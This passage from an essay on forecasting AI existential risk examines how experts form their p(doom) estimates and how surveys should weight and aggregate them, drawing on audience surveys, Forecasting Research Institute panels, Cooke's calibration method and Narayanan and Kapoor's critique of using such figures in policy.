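A longer and livelier presentation of the arguments did shift people's views, especially among those new to the arguments. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a public talk at Harvard based on his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and then took questions. Kestin and Soares report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that 89 audience members chose one of seven ranges for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, both before and after the event.

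| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The newcomers' credences were much less resilient. Before the talk, people's estimates had no significant relation to how much they had heard about the subject, so the newcomers' estimates did not move further just because they started lower. The fall in the experts' estimates is weak evidence because it came from two people.

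Moving further can be reasonable, because someone who hears an argument for the first time learns more from it than someone who already knew it, just as one more coin toss should change Beatrice's estimate more than Ahmed's. But the result does show that a newcomer's p(doom) can depend heavily on whether an interviewer asks before or after a persuasive talk.

Noise alone would not explain these results, because it would have moved about as many answers down as up, and 29 went up while only 6 went down. The people whom the talk persuaded either all learned the same thing, if it was sound, or now share the same error, if it was misleading, and the study does not show which.

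The survey of Soares's audience also had no comparison group that heard a talk from the other side, or no talk at all. Some attendees may have felt pressure to agree with him, even though their answers were anonymous. They had chosen to attend and were already far more worried than AI researchers, with an average estimate of 50.5% before the talk. The question also told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which the AI Impacts survey did not do. They reported how much they had known beforehand only after the event, which may have changed how some of them judged their earlier knowledge.

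### The same forecasters nine months later

The Harvard audience answered twice within about an hour, while the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a longer interval. The institute asked its panel how important AI will be by 2040, first in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. The panellists spread their probabilities over the levels of a scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9, and the institute calculated each person's average.

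Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% gave a second forecast within one point of their first. 15% raised their forecast by more than a point, and 11% lowered it by that much. The experts' mean forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

These forecasts look fairly stable, but one point is a wide margin on this scale. A panellist could go from expecting AI to matter as much as the credit card to expecting it to matter as much as electricity, and still count among the 74%. The larger movements, in both directions, are more informative. Everyone had access to the AI news of those nine months, and on average it raised forecasts, yet about one person in nine lowered theirs by more than a point. Some of them may have had good reasons. Others may have been in a different mood, or have forgotten what they thought in 2025 and worked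 out a new answer.

The institute could separate noise from the effect of news by repeating a question after a month with little relevant news. It should be put to panellists who have answered many other questions in between, since they are less likely to remember it. The institute could also ask panellists, before each question, whether they already had a forecast. The published figures do not distinguish standing credences from those formed on request, so they cannot show which are steadier.

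In the same round, the panel also made a forecast that can be checked much sooner, of the best result on a measure kept by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The measure is the length of the longest software tasks that AI models complete at least 80% of the time, counted in the time a human expert would need. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast for the best result by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. Few of them can have had a figure in mind before they were asked. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

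All three medians may well turn out too low, since better models have more than seven months left to appear. If the medians are too low, experts and laypeople will have made much the same mistake.

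## How to weight p(doom) figures in averages and in policy

Nobody has shown whether the credences AI experts already hold are more accurate than the ones they form when asked, but anyone who publishes an average has to choose how to weight the answers, even if they choose to weight them equally. Whether unequal weights are worth using depends partly on how much they would change the average.

### Sixty fresh answers and forty old ones

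Suppose 100 experts give a p(doom). Sixty of them formed their number on request, and their answers average 5%. The other forty had standing views, and theirs average 15%. With equal weights, the overall average is

0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 15% = 9%

If the aggregator, meaning the person who combines the answers, halves the weight of the fresh ones, the sixty experts count as thirty:

(30 × 5% + 40 × 15%) / 70 ≈ 10.7%

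The discount adds 1.7 percentage points, but it would add nothing if both groups averaged 5%. AI Impacts' 2023 survey was close to that case because people who had thought little about the subject gave the same median as the whole sample.

Even when the groups differ, the 1.7 points matter only if they would change a decision. Suppose a government is considering a rule that would remove a tenth of the risk, at a cost equal to 1% of the harm a catastrophe would do. The rule is worth its cost if p(doom) is above 10%, so the government would reject it at 9% and adopt it at 10.7%. If the rule cost a tenth as much, the government should adopt it at either figure, and if it cost three times as much, the government should reject it at either figure. If nobody knows whether the rule, at its original cost, would remove a twentieth of the risk or a fifth, the threshold could be anywhere from 5% to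 20%, and the government would learn more by studying the rule than by refining the average.

The type of average can matter more than the discount. Suppose everyone in each group gave exactly that group's average. Averaging in log-odds then gives 7.9% with equal weights and 9.5% with the discount. The median is 5% with equal weights, because most people said 5%, but it rises to 15% with the discount, because halving the weight of the sixty who said 5% leaves them with less than half of the total.

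### Five ways to set the weights

| Rule | What the aggregator assumes | Data needed | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Nobody can tell whose errors are larger | Only the answers | Recruit like-minded respondents or give extreme answers |
| Discount for little earlier thought | People who had thought more make smaller errors | Reports of earlier thought, and the size of its effect | Claim to have thought a lot |
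| Weights from performance | Skill on checkable questions carries over to extinction | Many forecasts with known outcomes | Do well on the test, then exaggerate p(doom) |
| Weights from stated reasons | Raters can recognise reasons that lead to accurate numbers | Written reasons and several raters | Write persuasively, or get a chatbot to do it |
| Ask twice and average | People make different errors each time | A second answer from the same people | Look up the first answer and repeat it |

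An equally weighted average of survey answers gives no weight to people who did not reply. AI Impacts tries to keep worried researchers from dominating its survey by inviting everyone it can reach who has published at certain venues and by describing the topic only as the future of AI progress. Katja Grace still thinks AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part. A handful of people wrote to her team to check that colleagues interested in safety had been invited. About 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 took part, and Portfolio reports a response rate of 10% for December 2024. The survey team thinks the later sample contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues.

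An aggregator who gives less weight to answers formed on the spot has to decide how much less. The inverse-variance rule would halve their weight if their errors had twice the variance of other answers' errors, or about 1.4 times the standard deviation. That ratio can't be estimated from the AI Impacts survey, because nobody knows the correct answers to its questions. Respondents who knew that earlier thought doubled their influence would also have a reason to overstate it. Asking how familiar they are with particular ideas, as Field did, would make overstating harder, especially if the list included an invented term to catch people who claim to know everything.

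Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk analysis, devised the best-known method of weighting experts by their performance. Experts answer questions from their own field whose answers the aggregator knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range, chosen so that she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below the range and a 5% chance of falling above it. If she judges her uncertainty well, then in 20 questions the truth should fall below her range about once, above it about once, and inside it about 18 times, half of them on each side of her middle estimate.

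Cooke's calibration score is roughly the probability that someone with accurate ranges would do at least this badly by chance. An expert whose 20 results split 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores about 0.6. An expert whose ranges are much too narrow, with results split 5, 5, 5 and 5, scores about 0.0001. Cooke multiplies this score by a measure of how informative the ranges are, because anyone can avoid misses by giving very wide ranges. If both experts' ranges were equally informative, the well-calibrated expert would get more than 4,000 times as much weight. An aggregator can also exclude experts whose calibration is too poor.

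This method ignores when people formed their p(doom), so Tomas could easily get more weight than Ruth. The Forecasting Research Institute is already collecting suitable data. It measures the accuracy of its panel's AI forecasts over time, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

Such a record may be weak evidence of skill at forecasting extinction. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues that forecasters earn their reputations on short-term questions with similar past cases, so a good record on ceasefires is no evidence of how well someone can judge an unprecedented event. The objection is weaker for some parts of an estimate. Success at predicting AI milestones is some evidence for Tomas's 0.8 probability that AI systems surpass people at nearly all work, but hardly any for his 0.5 probability that losing control of them leads to extinction or permanent disempowerment.

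The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also point out, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), that a forecaster can greatly exaggerate small risks and still score well. In a hypothetical example, Felix and Gina both know the true probability of every event. Felix always reports it, but Gina never says less than 1%. She exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000, yet she scores almost as well as Felix because they give identical answers about most events. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if the two forecast separate sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, each would need to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts before Felix had a 95% chance of a better logarithmic score, and a trillion for a better score on squared error.

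Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect such exaggeration from a track record, which is too strong. Much of the difference in scores comes from luck, because Felix and Gina are forecasting different events. If they answered the same questions, about a hundred thousand would be enough to reveal the exaggeration, or about a thousand if every question were about an event with a probability below 1%. Even a thousand is far more than most AI experts would answer.

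Weighting forecasts by their stated reasons would help Tomas, who can show his steps, and count against Ruth if she has forgotten hers. It would also take a lot of work. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), an account of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, draws on 1.7 million words of explanations from participants. One rater reading 240 words a minute would need about 118 hours to read them once. Raters may also prefer arguments for conclusions they already accept. Hiding the numbers would only partly fix this, because raters can often tell from an argument whether its author is worried. And if two experts gave the same good reasons but different figures, say 6% and 15%, even fair raters would have little basis for favoring one over the other.

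Asking people again after a delay reduces only the errors that vary from one occasion to the next, and averaging many people's answers already removes most of those. If each answer contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.75 in log-odds, the average of 100 answers contains noise of only 0.075. Asking everyone twice lowers that to 0.053 but does not reduce any error the respondents share. Repeat answers are more useful for measuring how noisy individual respondents' answers are, if they have forgotten their first answers.

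The second answer should also be private. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated AI risks over three rounds. In a Delphi study, participants usually see a summary of the group's answers between rounds and may revise their own. Seeing the summary can help them learn from one another, but it also makes their errors more alike.

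Experts who defer to each other before a survey cause a similar problem. Suppose Miriam thinks the risk is 4%. Ruth would say 20% on her own judgment, but she respects Miriam and reports 12%. Their reported figures average 8%, while their own judgments average 12%, because Miriam's opinion counts fully in her own figure and makes up half of Ruth's. People with standing credences have had more time to adjust them toward other people's figures.

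### Who already had an opinion

People who already had a p(doom) may have formed it for reasons that make them unrepresentative. Some went into AI safety because they were worried, and others have publicly dismissed the danger and would be embarrassed to change their minds. Cosmos Institute puts Yudkowsky's figure at roughly 95 to 100% and the investor Marc Andreessen's at 0%. A discount for fresh answers would give both men full weight and a careful newcomer like Tomas half as much. In an average of log-odds, Andreessen's zero would make the result zero even if everybody else said 50%.

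Suppose that, of the forty experts with standing views, 28 work on AI safety and give an average p(doom) of 21%, while the other 12 are public sceptics who average 1%. Halving the weight of the sixty fresh answers raises the safety researchers' share of the total weight from 28% to 40% and the sceptics' share from 12% to 17%.

Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons why these forecasters may be too worried. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and colleagues then reinforce that belief. Among safety researchers, a high p(doom) can be a way to show commitment. Forecasting also attracts people who are concerned about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some influences push the other way, but set those aside because they think people who want to restrict AI should have to justify their estimates. That may be a reasonable rule for a political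 debate, but an aggregator needs to allow for bias in both directions.

Interviews are even more open to selection bias than surveys. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that warns about AI risk, filmed interviews with 22 current and former employees of AI companies and had released 12 of them when the Czech technology site SMARTmania published *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. In one, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half. According to the article, Palisade acknowledges that the sample is not representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more willing to take part, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. Many of the interviewees have presumably thought about the risk for years, so giving less weight to answers formed on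 the spot would not correct the sample's bias.

Safety researchers may also have learned something by studying the danger. Suppose that half of the ten-point gap between our two groups comes from what the forty experts learned, and half from which people chose to study the subject. Correcting for selection then lowers the experts' average from 15% to 10%. The overall average becomes 7% with equal weights or 7.9% with the discount, both below the original 9%. Discounting the fresh answers without correcting for selection would instead raise the average to 10.7%, further from both corrected figures. In practice, nobody knows how much of the gap comes from selection, which is a good reason to publish the two groups' averages separately.

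### Whether governments should use the figures

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not rely on any of these averages. They cite the lack of similar past cases or a tested theory, and they also give a political reason. A government that restricts what people may do has to justify the restriction to them, and it can do so only if the forecaster has explained the forecast. Someone who predicts the winner of a horse race owes nobody an explanation. In their example, restrictions on releasing AI models openly would make companies and users give up open models they benefit from because of a number they could reasonably reject.

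Their main evidence is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. A quarter of the experts said 0.25% or less, and a quarter said 12% or more. The median superforecaster said 0.38%, and three quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. The participants had spent months on the questions and could earn money by persuading one another, yet few changed their minds.

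Narayanan and Kapoor object to the grounds for the estimates. They cannot be objecting mainly to haste, since these forecasters had months to think. Their objection therefore gives a government no reason to prefer Ruth's old figure to Ines's five-second one. If anything, their recommendations favour Tomas, because they want every forecast to come with an explanation of its method and evidence. They say policymakers should ignore surveys that present only researchers' combined numbers.

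*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* does not reject all forecasting. Its preface says that Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and considers its work extremely valuable. The paper says forecasts of AI milestones can help governments, because people can check them and learn whose forecasts to trust.

In a comment under the 2024 essay, a reader questions Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, asking how they can know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They could answer that we can sometimes tell whether a policy will raise or lower a risk without knowing how large the risk is. But to show this for AI restrictions, they would need arguments about the future of AI, and those arguments would also lack similar past cases to support them. Narayanan and Kapoor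 also recommend policies that would be useful even if the risk were negligible. The reader replies that policies should also work if the risk is high, which is a harder test.

### Numbers as signals and as guesses

Yudkowsky expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anybody builds it soon, but he wants people to stop trading p(doom) figures. In his 2008 essay "When (Not) To Use Probabilities", he advised against using non-numerical methods to produce what look like numerical probabilities. He would rather ask people what governments would have to do, at minimum, to prevent extinction. Their answers would show how they think the danger works. Two people who both say 10% may fear different things and want different policies. One may fear engineered viruses and want controls on DNA synthesis, while the other fears losing control of AI and wants companies to stop training larger models.

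However, his question is hard to answer without probabilities. A treaty might lower the risk from 20% to 2%, and someone would still have to decide whether that counts as preventing extinction.

Liron Shapira, who regularly asks guests on his debate show for their p(doom), defends it as a rough signal. He says that more than a third of them do not accept that the risk is between 10% and 90%, and that knowing this helps him understand their views on policy. For example, he found a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball much clearer once Tegmark had said more than 90% and Ball less than 0.1%. Discounting fresh answers is pointless for this purpose, because a guest who came up with "under 0.1%" on the spot has still told the audience which side he is on.

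Grace defends using the figures by arguing that governments have to guess anyway. When they decide whether to speed up a technology or regulate it, they are betting on how much good and harm it will do. In the earlier example, a government that rejects the rule is acting as if p(doom) were at most 10%, even if no minister has named a figure. Grace thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever has to decide. She adds that the survey disproves the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, and for that purpose small changes in the weights do not matter. But she regards the figures as rough estimates, and usually favours urgent further analysis over acting on the exact numbers.

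Critics reply that putting a number on a guess can make it worse. Narayanan and Kapoor describe experts turning vague fears into precise-looking figures, which officials then turn back into vague fears. They mention Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, a level many experts would find alarming. Cosmos Institute points out that governments prepare for pandemics without a headline probability of the next one. They can pay for several approaches at once, start with cheap, reversible measures, and decide in advance which observable harms will trigger stronger ones.

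Grace is right that governments cannot avoid guessing, but a survey average need not be the best guess available. An official who has read Carlsmith's argument and his reviewers' objections may guess better than one who has seen only a median.

### How lawmakers used "more than 10%"

In September 2026, American politicians responded to Hubinger's estimate. The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of extinction* quotes Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, saying Washington "needs to wake up and take this seriously". Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, called for a special session on AI. President Trump said he was not concerned about extinction but was worried about losing the AI race to China. Axios reports that Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, was arranging a briefing for senators on the dangers of AI.

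None of these statements gives a probability at which the government should act, or discusses how Hubinger reached his. The politicians treated the figure as a warning to heed or dismiss. Axios compares it to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. People can reject the figure and still want rules. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor in Canberra, calls such percentages "absolutely unscientific" in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, but urges governments to regulate AI.

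If officials only need to know whether the risk is high enough to act on, the weights may not matter. A reader commenting on Hanania's post argues that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance warrant much the same response because both are far too high. This is plausible for precautions with few drawbacks. But the difference could determine whether a long halt to AI development is justified, since a halt might delay cures for diseases.

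Another reader observes that some low forecasts probably assume that governments will restrict AI. Suppose an expert puts the risk at 20% without new rules and 2% with them. If she is almost sure that the rules will pass, she will report a p(doom) just over 2%. If an official then dropped the rules because her figure was low, the risk would rise to 20% by the expert's own estimate. The official could avoid this mistake by asking her for both figures, but not by giving her answer more or less weight.

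### What a survey should record

A survey should define the event exactly, including its deadline and any assumptions about policy. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists three estimates that show why. Hubinger's is more than 10% for extinction within a decade. Irving's is about 50%, with no time limit in the interview that Klainerman cites. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If Hubinger's figure is counted as 10%, the three average 43%, but this is not an estimate for any event that all three were considering.

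The survey should ask respondents about their earlier thinking before it asks for a probability, since working out an answer may change what they remember. Besides asking how much they had thought, as AI Impacts does, it could ask whether they already had a number in mind, when they last changed it, and whether it reflects their own judgment or partly defers to other people's. The last answer would help aggregators avoid counting the same opinion twice.

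Survey software can record how long each person spends on the extinction question, and a reader could use those times to separate answers like Ines's from answers like Tomas's. But a quick answer may also be a remembered one, so the time is informative only alongside the question about earlier numbers.

Respondents should explain their answers in a few sentences and say whether they reached them in steps. Since giving reasons can change a judgment, researchers could ask a random half of the sample for the number first and the other half for the reasons first. Comparing the halves would show whether the order affects the p(doom) figures people give.

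Finally, researchers should ask some respondents the same question again after about a month. If the correlation between the two sets of answers were about 0.7, 200 people would be enough to estimate it to within about 0.07. Publishing each person's answers anonymously would let readers who disagree about the right weights calculate their own averages.
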